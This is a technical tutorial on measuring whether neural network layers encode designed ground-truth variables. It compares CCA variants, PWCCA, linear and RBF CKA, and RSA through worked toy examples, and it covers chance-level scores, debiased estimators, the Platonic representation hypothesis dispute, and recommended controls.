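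Morcos and colleagues tested PWCCA on artificial layers of 200 units and 2,000 inputs. Two layers shared between 20 and 199 dimensions of signal, up to a rotation, and weak independent noise filled the remaining units. As the share of signal fell, the unweighted mean correlation dropped steeply, PWCCA stayed fairly constant, and SVCCA lay between the two. The weak directions in this test were noise, so the test favours any method that gives them little weight.

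They then applied PWCCA to image classifiers. In later layers, networks trained on correct labels were more similar to one another than networks that had memorised random labels. Wider networks were also more similar to one another than narrow ones, and the more similar groups had higher test accuracy (accuracy and PWCCA distance had a correlation of −0.96). *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) found that PWCCA performed far better than either plain CCA summary in its benchmarks, although PWCCA changes a lot with the random seed.

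The choice of summary can change the score substantially. The tutorial compares the second hidden layers, 500 units each, of two networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. On the same 10,000 images, mean CCA is 0.41, PWCCA is 0.72, SVCCA with 20 directions is 0.73, and the mean of the 20 highest correlations is 0.96. The tutorial describes SVCCA and PWCCA as heuristics based on the idea that low-variance directions may not be meaningful signal, and warns that this idea may fail in some settings, such as networks whose units saturate.

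The idea behind PWCCA's weighting fails in a ground-truth comparison whenever a network encodes a designed variable weakly, and the score then depends on which table supplies the weights. C's canonical directions within the activations are z1, with a correlation of 1, and u, with a correlation of 0. The first unit has ten times the range of the second, so the weights are 10/11 and 1/11, and the score is 10/11, or 0.91. Within the ground truth, the directions are z1 and z2, which have equal weight, so the score is 0.5. The first score is high because most of C's activity follows a ground-truth variable, while the second is lower because half the ground truth is missing, which a test of recovery should detect.

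Morcos and colleagues noted in a footnote that PWCCA is not symmetric. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) writes out the weighting in both directions, and *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* (2022) points out that the original version could have taken its weights from the other table. Neither table is a better source of weights when both are layers of similar networks, but when one contains the ground-truth variables, it is clearly the better source.

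Some studies also truncate before applying PWCCA, which brings back the problem PWCCA was meant to avoid. The 2020 study of word representations computes its weighted mean from the SVCCA correlations, and Morcos and colleagues removed low-variance directions in their comparison of generalising and memorising networks. With a 99% variance threshold on C, only z1 remains on the activation side, so activation weighting gives a score of 1.

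In wide layers, weighting by the activations can also make the score depend on an arbitrary choice of direction. For example, if a layer has the units 10·z1, u and 5·v, where v is a second nuisance variable, the first canonical correlation is 1 and the second is 0. Any mixture of u and v can serve as the second direction, because all of them have zero correlation with z2. If the software returns u, the score is 10/11, or 0.91, and if it returns v, the score is 10/15, or 0.67. With real data the correlations are never exactly zero, but sampling noise then determines which direction is returned.

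Ground-truth weighting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If there are three equally scaled variables and a layer contains only the first, the score can range from 0.26 to 0.33, depending on how the software rotates the two missing directions. This happens because the weights use absolute values. Squaring both the products in the weights and the correlations fixes the score in this example at 1/3. Kornblith and colleagues proved that this squared form equals the R² of a linear regression that predicts the weighting table from the other table. Their proof requires the weighting table to have fewer columns than the other, as a ground-truth table almost always does.

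### The version to use against designed variables

The table gives each version's score for the four networks. "Retained" means that the average runs over the smaller number of retained directions.

| Version | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA or mean squared CCA, divided by k | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance, retained | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance, divided by k | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
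| SVCCA, 99% of summed singular values, divided by k | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| PWCCA, weighted by activations | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| PWCCA, weighted by ground truth | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Mean squared CCA, computed without truncation and with k as the divisor, is the best default for a claim of linear recovery. It has the invariances that suit this claim, and it falls by 1/k for each independent direction that is missing. The experimenter should also report the k individual correlations, since there are usually only a few and they show whether an intermediate score comes from one missing direction or several noisy ones.

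The correlations don't show which named variable is missing, so the report also needs the R² for predicting each variable from the activations. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) lists regression R² among the common measures for comparing learned representations with known factors. If every column of Z has variance 1, the average of the per-variable R² values equals the squared, ground-truth-weighted form of PWCCA. This average is also the better single number to report when the designed variables are strongly correlated and each matters individually. If the columns were not standardised, the overall R² would depend on the choice of units. With 10·z1 and z2 as the ground truth, for example, C's overall R² would be 0.99.

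Truncation is most justified when inputs are scarce, because CCA needs many more inputs than directions to avoid inflated scores. Collecting more inputs is better, and is often easy in an artificial environment. If that is impossible, the experimenter can reduce X to a number of components fixed in advance, while leaving Z whole and still dividing by k. A low score may then mean either that the layer lacks the variable or that truncation removed it. Repeating the calculation with more components, and comparing each score with the chance score for that number of components, helps to distinguish the two.

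A reader cannot reproduce a score from "SVCCA = 0.8" alone, whichever version the experimenter used. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) collected about 100 measures from 14 code packages and used CKA to show that calculations with the same name can give very different scores for the same data. A description of a CCA-family score has to include the truncation rule for each table, whether the correlations are squared, the denominator, and which table supplies any weights.

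## Computing CKA and RSA

Unlike CCA, CKA and RSA depend on how strongly a layer encodes each variable. CKA and RSA use almost the same calculation, but common versions of them give network C scores from 0.50 to 0.87.

### Linear CKA, step by step

Kornblith and colleagues define linear CKA through a short calculation:

1. Center every column of X and Z.
2. Make a square table of similarities from each, K = XXᵀ and L = ZZᵀ. The entry for two inputs is their dot product: multiply their activations unit by unit and add the products.
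3. Multiply each entry of K by the matching entry of L, add up the results and divide by (n − 1)². This gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC).
4. Normalise, so that the overall scale of either table stops mattering:

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

In network A, two images with the same position and size have a similarity of 2, whatever their backgrounds. Images that differ in only one of these variables have a similarity of 0, and images that differ in both have a similarity of −2. These values are identical to those in the ground truth's table L, so A's CKA is 1.

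In C, the similarity is 101 or 99 when two shapes are on the same side and −99 or −101 when they are on opposite sides, regardless of size. The products of K and L add up to 6,400, so HSIC is 6,400/49, or about 131, compared with 128/49, or about 2.6, for A. C's HSIC is fifty times A's, even though C lacks a variable, because C's first unit has a large range. A raw HSIC value is therefore weak evidence of recovery. Step 4 corrects for the range. C's HSIC with itself is 640,064/49 and the ground truth's HSIC with itself is 128/49, which gives C a CKA of 0.707.

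Centering the columns is enough for dot products. For other measures of similarity, the general formula centers the square tables instead:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)², where H = I − 11ᵀ/n

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying a table by H on both sides subtracts the row average and the column average from each entry, then adds back the overall average.

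### The same score from covariances

The sum in step 3 also equals the sum of the squared dot products between every column of X and every column of Z. CKA therefore has a second form, which never compares inputs with inputs:

CKA = Σ cov(xᵢ, zⱼ)² / (√Σ cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)² × √Σ cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)²)

Each sum runs over all pairs of columns. For C, the only nonzero covariance between a unit and a variable is the one between 10·z1 and z1, which is 10, so the numerator is 10² = 100. The units have variances of 100 and 1, and the variables each have a variance of 1, so the denominator is √10,001 × √2 and the score is again 0.707.

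This form is usually the better one to program. With 10,000 inputs and 512 units, K has 100 million entries, while the covariance matrix of the units has about 262,000. The input-by-input matrices are smaller only if the layer has more units than inputs.

### CKA as CCA weighted by variance

Kornblith and colleagues rewrite both indices in terms of principal components, which shows exactly where they part. Let λᵢ be the variance along the i-th component of the activations, μⱼ the variance along the j-th component of the ground truth, and rᵢⱼ the correlation between the two components. Then

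mean squared CCA = Σ rᵢⱼ² / k

CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ rᵢⱼ² / (√Σλᵢ² × √Σμⱼ²)

CCA and CKA add up the same squared correlations, but CCA counts them equally, while CKA multiplies each by the variances of the two variables being correlated. Variance scales with the square of the range, so a unit with ten times the range of another counts a hundred times as much. Replacing C's background unit with z2, which turns C into B, adds only 1 to CKA's numerator of 100 and raises the score from 0.707 to 0.714.

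SVCCA and PWCCA also give more influence to directions with high variance, but CKA needs no threshold and treats the two tables alike. This symmetry is slightly misleading in a ground-truth comparison because training determines the λs, while the experimenter sets the μs by choosing the scale of each column of Z.

Ridge CCA adds a constant to each unit's variance. As the constant grows, the suitably normalised score moves from mean squared CCA towards linear CKA. Orthonormalising both tables before computing CKA gives mean squared CCA multiplied by √(k/p), where k is the number of variables and p the number of units. If the activations of 512 units are whitened (made uncorrelated, with equal variances), their CKA with two variables therefore cannot exceed 0.0625, even if the layer contains both variables perfectly.

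### What a score of 1 requires

CKA reaches 1 only if K is a multiple of L. The centered activations are then a rotated and uniformly scaled copy of the ground truth, so the layer contains only the designed variables, in the same proportions as in Z.

*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sensitivity from specificity. A response is sensitive to a feature if it carries a large share of the information about that feature, and specific to it if the feature accounts for a large share of the response's variability.

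CKA combines sensitivity and specificity into one score. Suppose a layer contains m of the k designed variables plus q nuisance variables, with one variable per unit. All the variables are independent, equally scaled and take values of ±1. The layer's sensitivity to the ground truth is m/k, its specificity is m/(m + q), and its CKA is the square root of their product. If there are two designed variables, z1 and z2, a layer consisting of z1 alone scores √(1/2 × 1), or 0.71. A layer with z1, z2 and two nuisance units also scores 0.71, from √(1 × 1/2), even though only the first layer is missing half the ground truth.

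The square root also makes missing variables look less serious than they are. A network that lacks one of two variables scores 0.71, and one that lacks one of ten scores 0.95, which many readers would take for near-perfect recovery. But these figures are also upper limits. If the columns of Z are uncorrelated and have variance 1, a layer whose units are all uncorrelated with one of the k variables cannot score above √((k − 1)/k), whatever else it contains. A higher score therefore rules out a complete absence, apart from sampling error, but a lower score does not show that anything is missing.

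The threshold depends on the ground-truth variables having equal scale. If the experimenter had recorded 10·z1 and z2 as the ground truth, C would score 0.9999 despite not containing z2. If the ground truth had been z1 and 10·z2, B would score only 200/10,001, or 0.02, even though it contains both variables. Giving every column of Z a variance of 1 is a sensible default unless the claim specifies other proportions.

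### Kernel-target alignment, where CKA began

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Older machine learning methods, such as support vector machines, learn entirely from these similarities, so the choice of kernel matters a great deal. In 2001, Nello Cristianini and colleagues proposed scoring a kernel before training by measuring its alignment with an ideal table made from the known labels. This is very close to comparing a layer with ground truth, because with labels of +1 and −1, the ideal table is ZZᵀ for a Z with a single column.

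The original alignment did not center the tables. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, showed why centering matters. They placed a fraction of the points at −1 with the label −1 and the rest at +1 with the label +1, then used a kernel that adds 1 to every dot product. Position predicts the label perfectly, yet uncentered alignment is 0.71 when the classes are equally large and rises towards 1 as one class's share of the points grows. Centered alignment is 1 for any mix of the two classes.

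On five real datasets, Cortes and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.998 between a kernel's centered alignment and its accuracy. Without centering, the correlation was −0.45 on one of the datasets. They also proved that a kernel with high centered alignment always allows a good predictor.

A kernel can support perfect classification and still have a low CKA with the labels. *The Confidence Score* (Hofer and v. Mohrenschildt, 2026) gives an example with eight points in two classes, where the kernel treats each class as two unrelated pairs. A classifier using this kernel can label every point correctly when trained on the other seven, but the kernel's CKA with the labels is only 0.58. With more pairs, the accuracy stays perfect and CKA falls towards 0. Keeping distinctions within a class lowers the kernel's CKA, much as encoding anything beyond Z lowers a layer's. High alignment with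 known labels is therefore better evidence than low alignment, and the same holds for designed variables.

Linear CKA is the same quantity as two older statistics, Tucker's congruence coefficient (1951) and the RV coefficient (1976). Kornblith and colleagues introduced it for comparing network layers in 2019.

### The RBF kernel and its bandwidth

Replacing the dot product with another kernel gives a nonlinear CKA. The usual choice is the RBF kernel,

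k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

where the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With a very large σ, the score approaches that of linear CKA. With a very small one, each input resembles only itself, so any two tables that give every input a different row agree almost perfectly.

A layer whose only unit is z1·z2 has a linear CKA of 0 with the ground truth, since the product correlates with neither variable. Its RBF CKA is 0.17 if σ equals the median distance between inputs and 0.54 if σ is 0.4 times the median. The experimenter chooses σ and so could report either number for the same layer.

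Kornblith and colleagues tested RBF bandwidths by measuring how often a layer's most similar layer in a separately trained network was the corresponding one. The rate was 99.1% with the bandwidth σ set to 0.4 times the median distance and 80.6% at 0.2 times, compared with 99.3% for linear CKA. These results give little reason to prefer RBF CKA, though the test compared two networks and involved no known variables. An experimenter who uses RBF CKA for a ground-truth comparison should fix σ in advance and report it.

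### RSA and the ground-truth distance table

RSA starts from distances, whereas CKA starts from similarities. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) describes software that finds one activity pattern for each condition, computes the distance between every pair of patterns, and compares the resulting table with a second one. For the example networks, a condition is a combination of position and size, and its pattern is the average over the two backgrounds. This gives four conditions and six distances.

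With squared Euclidean distances, the ground truth puts conditions that differ in one variable 4 apart and conditions that differ in both 8 apart. Averaging changes nothing in A, so its distances are the same and its RSA score is 1. In C, averaging removes the background unit and leaves only 10·z1:

| Pair of conditions differs in | Number of pairs | Ground truth and A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 2 | 4 | 400 |
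| Size only | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 8 | 400 |

The Pearson correlation between C's six distances and the ground truth's six is 0.50.

Averaging changes the scores. Without it there are eight images and 28 distances, and C's score rises to 0.64. The extra pairs include images that differ only in background. Their distance is 0 in the ground truth and only 4 in C, where other distances reach 404, so they add agreement that has nothing to do with size. Averaging can also make a network look better than it is. It removes the variation in D's background unit, which makes D indistinguishable from A. That is acceptable for a claim about the average response to each condition, but for a claim about the geometry of the whole layer, the comparison has to include the variation that averaging removes.

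The ground-truth table is a hypothesis about what the network should treat as similar. Squared Euclidean distances make its content easy to see because, as van den Bosch and colleagues note, they add up over orthogonal dimensions. The table is a weighted sum of one table per variable:

D = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂

D₁ contains the distances in position alone, and D₂ contains the distances in size alone. Multiplying a column of Z by ten multiplies its weight by a hundred. When the weight on position is multiplied by a hundred in this way, C's RSA score rounds to 1.00.

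An experimenter can also build the table without coordinates. Nili and colleagues describe, for example, model tables that treat several stimuli as alike because they share a semantic feature. For a maze, the table could contain the number of steps between each pair of places. For orientation, it could contain the shorter distance around the circle, so that 359 degrees is close to 1 degree, whereas subtracting the raw values would put them far apart.

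The correlation distance (1 minus the correlation between two rows) is the classical choice for brain data, but it is unusable for a ground truth with few variables. With two variables, each row of Z has only two numbers, so the correlation between two rows is always 1 or −1, or undefined if either row's numbers are equal. Even for wide layers, van den Bosch and colleagues warn that this distance can be large between two very weak responses that no decoder could distinguish.

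The second choice is how to compare the tables. According to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), the original proposal was to use Spearman's rank correlation between the entries above the diagonal. Nili and colleagues also recommend rank correlations, because a brain scanner may distort distances in ways nobody can model. This problem doesn't arise when activations are read directly from a network.

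Nili and colleagues prefer Kendall's τ_A for tables with many equal distances. It counts how many pairs of distances have the same order in both tables. Designed variables produce many ties, which add nothing to the score, so A scores only 8/15 (0.53) for a perfect match, and C scores 4/15. Anyone who reports τ_A for a ground-truth comparison should also report the highest value possible for that table.

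### How RSA and CKA are related

Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that the two indices differ mainly in centering. The squared distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. The first term is constant along a row and the second along a column, so subtracting row and column averages removes both and leaves −2 times the centered similarities. This common factor of −2 cancels in cosine similarity, which is the sum of products divided by the product of the two tables' lengths. RSA with squared Euclidean distances, centered tables and cosine similarity is therefore identical to linear CKA.

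Most RSA software leaves out this centering, and the differences can be large:

| Version, averaged over backgrounds | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, no centering | 1 | 0.87 |
| Cosine similarity, rows and columns centered (linear CKA) | 1 | 0.71 |
| Pearson correlation of the six distances | 1 | 0.50 |
| Kendall's τ_A of the six distances | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Uncentered cosine similarity between distance tables is inflated because distances are never negative. Williams shows that for three points in a plane, this similarity cannot fall below 1/3. For example, suppose the first two points coincide in one arrangement, and the third lies midway between the first two in the other. The arrangements have a CKA of 0 but an uncentered cosine similarity of 1/3.

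Pearson correlation subtracts one overall average, which is a weaker form of centering. In the example, all rows of a distance table have the same average, so the gap between 0.71 and 0.50 arises only because CKA includes the diagonal, where each condition's distance from itself is 0, and the usual RSA leaves it out. Those zeros match in every pair of tables. They make up a quarter of the entries when there are four conditions, but hardly matter when there are hundreds.

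On real data the versions may agree better than these small tables suggest. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) scored many brain regions by their alignment with models. Across regions, the CKA scores correlated at 0.91 with the scores from RSA with Pearson correlation. CKA gave higher alignment to one high-level visual area and lower alignment to early visual areas, which the study attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components. Two indices can rank regions similarly and still give any one region quite different scores, so a CKA of 0.7 and an RSA of 0.7 are not interchangeable.

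### CKA as agreement between decoders

CKA has a decoding interpretation as well as a geometric one. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) consider giving every input an arbitrary target value, then training one linear decoder on each table to produce those values. The similarity of the tables for that target is the dot product of the two decoders' outputs. Averaging this similarity over random targets that have equal variance and are uncorrelated across inputs, then normalising, gives linear CKA exactly.

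The decoders behind CKA are crude because their only constraint is a penalty on large weights, which makes the best weight for each unit proportional to that unit's covariance with the target. Penalising the size of the output instead gives ordinary least-squares regression, and the average agreement becomes mean squared CCA. For example, in a layer with the units z1 + u and u, least squares recovers z1 by subtracting the second unit from the first. The CKA decoder outputs z1 + u, because u does not correlate with z1 and the second unit therefore gets no weight.

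For network C, let a, b and c be the covariances of a random target with z1, z2 and u. C's decoder outputs 100a·z1 + c·u, and the ground truth's decoder outputs a·z1 + b·z2. They share only the z1 term. On average a², b² and c² are equal, so the normalised agreement is 100/√(10,001 × 2), or about 0.707. C's decoder does not respond to z2, even though z2 contributes, on average, half of the output of the ground truth's decoder.

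When one table is a set of designed variables, a high CKA therefore means that simple decoders trained on the layer behave, on average over arbitrary labellings of the inputs, much like decoders given the true variables. It is not an accuracy and does not show that each variable is decodable, because most arbitrary labellings have little to do with variables such as position or size. Harvey and colleagues also derive a worst-case score, for the target on which the decoders agree least. This score is useless with few variables and many inputs, because some target is always uncorrelated with every column of Z, which keeps the score from rising above 0.

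Their framework offers a better option for this purpose, which is to fix the decoding targets. They suggest that a chosen decoding task may suit hypothesis-driven comparisons, but leave open which sets of targets make sense. An experimenter who built the environment can use the columns of Z. With those targets and least-squares decoders, the dot product of the two decoders' outputs, divided by the squared length of the variable's column, is the R² of predicting that variable from the activations. C then scores 1 for position and 0 for size, whereas CKA gives a single score of 0.71.

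## Finding the score that chance would give

Suppose a layer has 50 units that output random numbers, unrelated to z1 and z2. With 100 inputs, its mean squared CCA with the two variables will be about 0.51. That is slightly more than network C's exact score of 0.5, although C contains one of the variables perfectly. To interpret a score, an experimenter therefore needs to know the chance score, the value the index takes when activations and variables are unrelated.

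### Why unrelated tables agree

Two unrelated columns rarely have a correlation of exactly 0 in a finite sample, and squaring keeps positive and negative correlations from cancelling on average. With n inputs, their squared correlation averages 1/(n − 1). A regression on p independent units explains p/(n − 1) of an unrelated variable's variance on average, because each added unit gives it another way to fit the variable. Mean squared CCA has the same average, which is 50/99 for 50 units and 100 inputs. Without the squaring, mean CCA would be about 0.71.

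For linear CKA, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over every possible shuffling of one table's rows:

chance CKA = √(PR(X) × PR(Z)) / (n − 1)

The participation ratio (PR) measures how many directions share the variance. It is the square of the sum of the principal components' variances, divided by the sum of the squared variances. Network A has a ratio of 2 because its two units vary equally, while B has a ratio of 1.02 because nearly all its variance lies along z1.

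In a sample of 100 inputs, 50 unrelated Gaussian units have a participation ratio of about 33, because some directions vary more than others by chance. Two Gaussian variables have a ratio of about 1.9, so the chance CKA between the units and the variables is 0.08. A layer of 1,000 units has a ratio of about 90, so two unrelated layers of that size have a CKA of 0.91.

| Average score for unrelated data, 100 inputs | 50 units and 2 variables | 1,000 units and 2 variables | 1,000 units and 1,000 units |
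|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| RSA, Pearson correlation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most warnings about CKA's bias concern the last column, where both tables are wide. The bias is much smaller when a layer is compared with a few designed variables. The participation ratio of Z cannot exceed k, the number of variables, and that of X cannot exceed n − 1. Chance CKA is therefore at most √(k/(n − 1)), however wide the layer is. For two variables and 100 inputs, the limit is 0.14.

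CCA has no such limit, because its chance score depends on the number of units. For a layer of 512 units, CCA needs 10,241 inputs to bring its chance score down to 0.05, whereas 801 inputs are enough to keep CKA's chance score with two variables at or below 0.05.

Chance agreement also inflates the score of a layer that has recovered only part of the ground truth. Suppose we widen network C to 50 units by adding 48 random ones. With 100 inputs, the layer still predicts z1 perfectly, and its 49 irrelevant units account for about half the variance of z2 by chance. The mean squared CCA therefore rises from 0.5 to about 0.75.

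### When every layer gets the same score

Kornblith and colleagues prove that any index unchanged by invertible linear maps of the activations must give two layers of equal width the same score against any third table, if each layer has at least as many linearly independent units as there are inputs.

The proof is short when the number of units equals the number of inputs. The activation matrices X and Y are then square and invertible, so A = X⁻¹Y is also invertible, and XA = Y. An invertible linear map therefore turns one layer into the other, and such maps don't change the index. If the layers are wider, we can add rows to both matrices until they are square and invertible, and the same construction works.

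CCA gives a perfect score of 1 whenever a layer has n − 1 independent units for n inputs, because after centering those units can reproduce any column of n numbers exactly. A 5 × 5 grid with one row per square has only 25 inputs, so a layer with 512 units would typically get a perfect CCA score for horizontal and vertical position, and also for 25 random numbers. CKA avoids this guaranteed perfect score because it is sensitive to stretching of the representation, but with two variables and 25 inputs its chance score can still be as high as 0.29.

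In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) measured the chance scores of many indices on unrelated random tables, with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units. PWCCA came close to its maximum once there were as many units as inputs. SVCCA hardly changed with the number of units, because Gröger et al. kept a fixed number of components. RSA stayed near 0, because the correlation between distances in unrelated tables is as likely to be negative as positive.

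### Debiased estimators

CKA's chance agreement comes from the diagonals of the two similarity tables, because every input is similar to itself in both, whether or not the tables are related. Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonals and adjusts the centering to match. Shi and colleagues prove that its average over all shufflings is exactly 0, with a typical deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))). For 100 inputs that is 0.014, regardless of how many dimensions either representation has.

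*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with random tables that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns (the formula above gives 0.07 for 10 columns and 0.71 for 250,000), while debiased CKA stayed at 0.

They then compared two image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Shuffling the brain data barely lowered ordinary CKA for fMRI and did not lower it at all for MEG, which records magnetic fields outside the head. Debiased CKA was 0 for the shuffled data. For the unshuffled data, it was slightly positive for fMRI and 0 for MEG. Without the shuffled control, ordinary CKA would have suggested that the classifiers matched both kinds of recording.

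The corresponding correction for mean squared CCA is the adjusted R² of ordinary regression:

adjusted score = (score − p/(n − 1)) / (1 − p/(n − 1))

The formula lowers the widened C's score from 0.75 to 0.49, close to the true 0.5. It can't be used once p reaches n − 1, because every layer then scores 1 and the formula divides by 0.

*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that debiased CKA underestimates the alignment of full populations when an experimenter records only some of their units. If a sample of Q units comes from a population with participation ratio γ, the score shrinks by a factor of about 1/√(1 + (γ − 1)/Q), and sampling the other population shrinks it again. Two perfectly aligned populations with γ = 300 score only 0.40 when the experimenter records 200 units from each.

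Their own estimator also leaves out products of a unit with itself, and it recovered the true value in simulations with few units. It removes the bias from each HSIC term, but CKA is a ratio of these terms, so some bias remains.

This correction is usually unnecessary for an experimenter who trained the network, because they can record the whole layer and the designed variables are complete by definition. It matters if they keep only some of the units to save memory. For example, with 50 random units from a layer with a participation ratio of 50, debiased CKA would fall to about 71% of the full layer's value.

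No estimator can remove CKA's bias completely. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove this and propose estimating a distance instead:

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2·HSIC(K, L)

Each similarity table is first divided by its number of columns. The squared distance, CKD², has an unbiased estimator. The estimator's variance is at most a constant times CKD²·ε + ε², where ε is the sum of 1/(number of inputs) and 1/(number of units) for each network. The dimension of the input space does not affect this rate. In random networks, trained image classifiers and recordings from macaque visual cortex, the error fell most efficiently when the numbers of inputs and units were about equal.

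CKD suits comparisons between two sampled populations better than comparisons with ground truth. The bound assumes that the columns of both tables are random draws from larger populations, but z1 and z2 are the entire ground truth. The distance also depends on scale, which Xiong and colleagues list as a limitation. Doubling all of network A's activations raises its squared distance to the ground truth from 0 to 4.5, even though A still contains both variables.

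### The dispute over the Platonic representation hypothesis

Chance scores have become central to the dispute over the Platonic representation hypothesis. This is the claim by MIT researchers that AI models are converging on a shared representation of reality, even when one model learns from images and another from text. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores rise with model size. But larger models also have wider layers, which raise chance CKA, and more layers to compare, which makes a high best-match score more likely by chance.

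Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,024 image-text pairs, with 204 pairings of a vision model and a language model. For each pairing, they took the highest score over all pairs of layers. They then shuffled the texts relative to the images and recomputed the highest score many times to get a threshold that scores from shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time. The calibrated score is 0 at or below the threshold and rises linearly to 1 for a perfect match.

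Gröger and colleagues measured the trend as the correlation between the language model's capability and the score. Calibration reduced this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, but only from 0.85 to 0.84 for nearest-neighbour overlap, which is the share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. The chance score of this overlap is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, at any width. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close together but not on the overall geometry, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. All 204 pairings still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, so the dispute is about the trend, not about whether the models have anything in common.

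Two later papers questioned the conclusion. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) used the same calibration but distinguished agreement about relations between inputs from agreement about distances. It took one measure, the overlap between models' minimum spanning trees (the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs), as evidence of shared global structure. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the overlap is mostly another local measure.

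Shi and colleagues' main objection concerns the search over layers. The highest shuffled CKA tends to come from the layers with the largest participation ratios, while the highest real CKA may come from other layers, so calibration can subtract the chance score of one layer pair from the real score of another. If the largest chance score grows faster with model size than the real score does, the trend disappears or reverses even though the representations are the same.

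In tests on four families of language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1 and from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA. For Pythia, where the real scores grew faster than the threshold, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. Fixing the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, did not change the sign of the calibrated trend in any of the four families.

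This evidence is also limited. Two of the families had only three model sizes each, too few for a significant trend. A simpler normalisation of the activations also reversed both trends at the middle layer of BLOOMZ, changing the CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00 and the neighbour trend from 0.84 to −0.92.

The two groups also disagree about debiased CKA, which the width problem should not affect. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration reduced its trend from 0.65 to −0.01 across all pairings. Shi and colleagues found a change of at most 0.06 within any family. The rise in ordinary CKA and its disappearance after calibration are therefore both weak evidence about whether global convergence occurs. An experimenter comparing a layer with designed variables can avoid the problem by choosing the layer before seeing any scores.

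### Five controls

**Shuffled pairing** comes first because it takes little compute and works for every index. The experimenter shuffles the rows of Z, leaves X alone and recomputes the score. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 repetitions, and Brbić Lab's project page for *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* includes a short Python example. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + the number of shuffles). If the experimenter reports the best score from several layers, they must apply each shuffle to all of those layers and take the best score again. This control keeps the experimenter from concluding that a layer tracks the variables when unrelated tables with the same shapes and variances would score as high.

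Shuffling individual rows assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, but successive frames of a video are not. Within a single video, a unit whose activation rises slowly will correlate with any variable that also rises slowly. Shuffling the frames destroys both trends, which makes the chance score too low. Swapping whole episodes of equal length preserves the trends and breaks only the pairing between activations and variables.

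A score can be statistically significant and still have the wrong value. Xiong and colleagues object that this kind of calibration sets a zero point but does not correct the bias from sampling few inputs or units. Calibration also subtracts a high percentile of the shuffled scores instead of their average. The calibrated score for the widened C would be about 0.4, which is too low.

CCA and regression give a better estimate of how strongly the layer and the variables are related when the experimenter fits the weights on one set of inputs and computes the correlations or R² on **held-out inputs**. For the widened C, weights fitted on 100 inputs predict z1 perfectly on new inputs, but the R² for z2 drops from about 0.5 to about −1, which is worse than always guessing the average. This check keeps the experimenter from concluding that the layer encodes a variable when the weights have only fitted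 accidents of the sample. CKA and RSA have no weights to fit, but an experimenter who used the scores to choose a layer or a kernel width should report the score on inputs not used for that choice. With video, the held-out set should consist of whole episodes, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

Comparison with **an untrained network** that has the same architecture and inputs shows how much of the score training produced. Without it, an experimenter might credit training with structure that the architecture passes on from the input. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on two different image datasets had similar early layers. Similarity with untrained networks was much lower, so the shared structure depended on training. The comparison should use several random initializations, since any one set of weights may be unusual.

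Shuffling cannot replace this control, because random weights can preserve much of the input's geometry, so an untrained network may have a real relation to the ground truth. Papers disagree about whether that counts as similarity. Gröger and colleagues passed the same Gaussian inputs through pairs of independent random networks, treated the results as unrelated, and reported a calibrated CKA of 0. Chun and colleagues use a very similar construction as their example of perfect alignment. They give two populations of random linear units the same inputs. With enough units, both populations reproduce the distances between the inputs, so their true CKA is 1. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, uses both shuffled pairs and random networks as controls when testing similarity measures on networks whose relation is known exactly.

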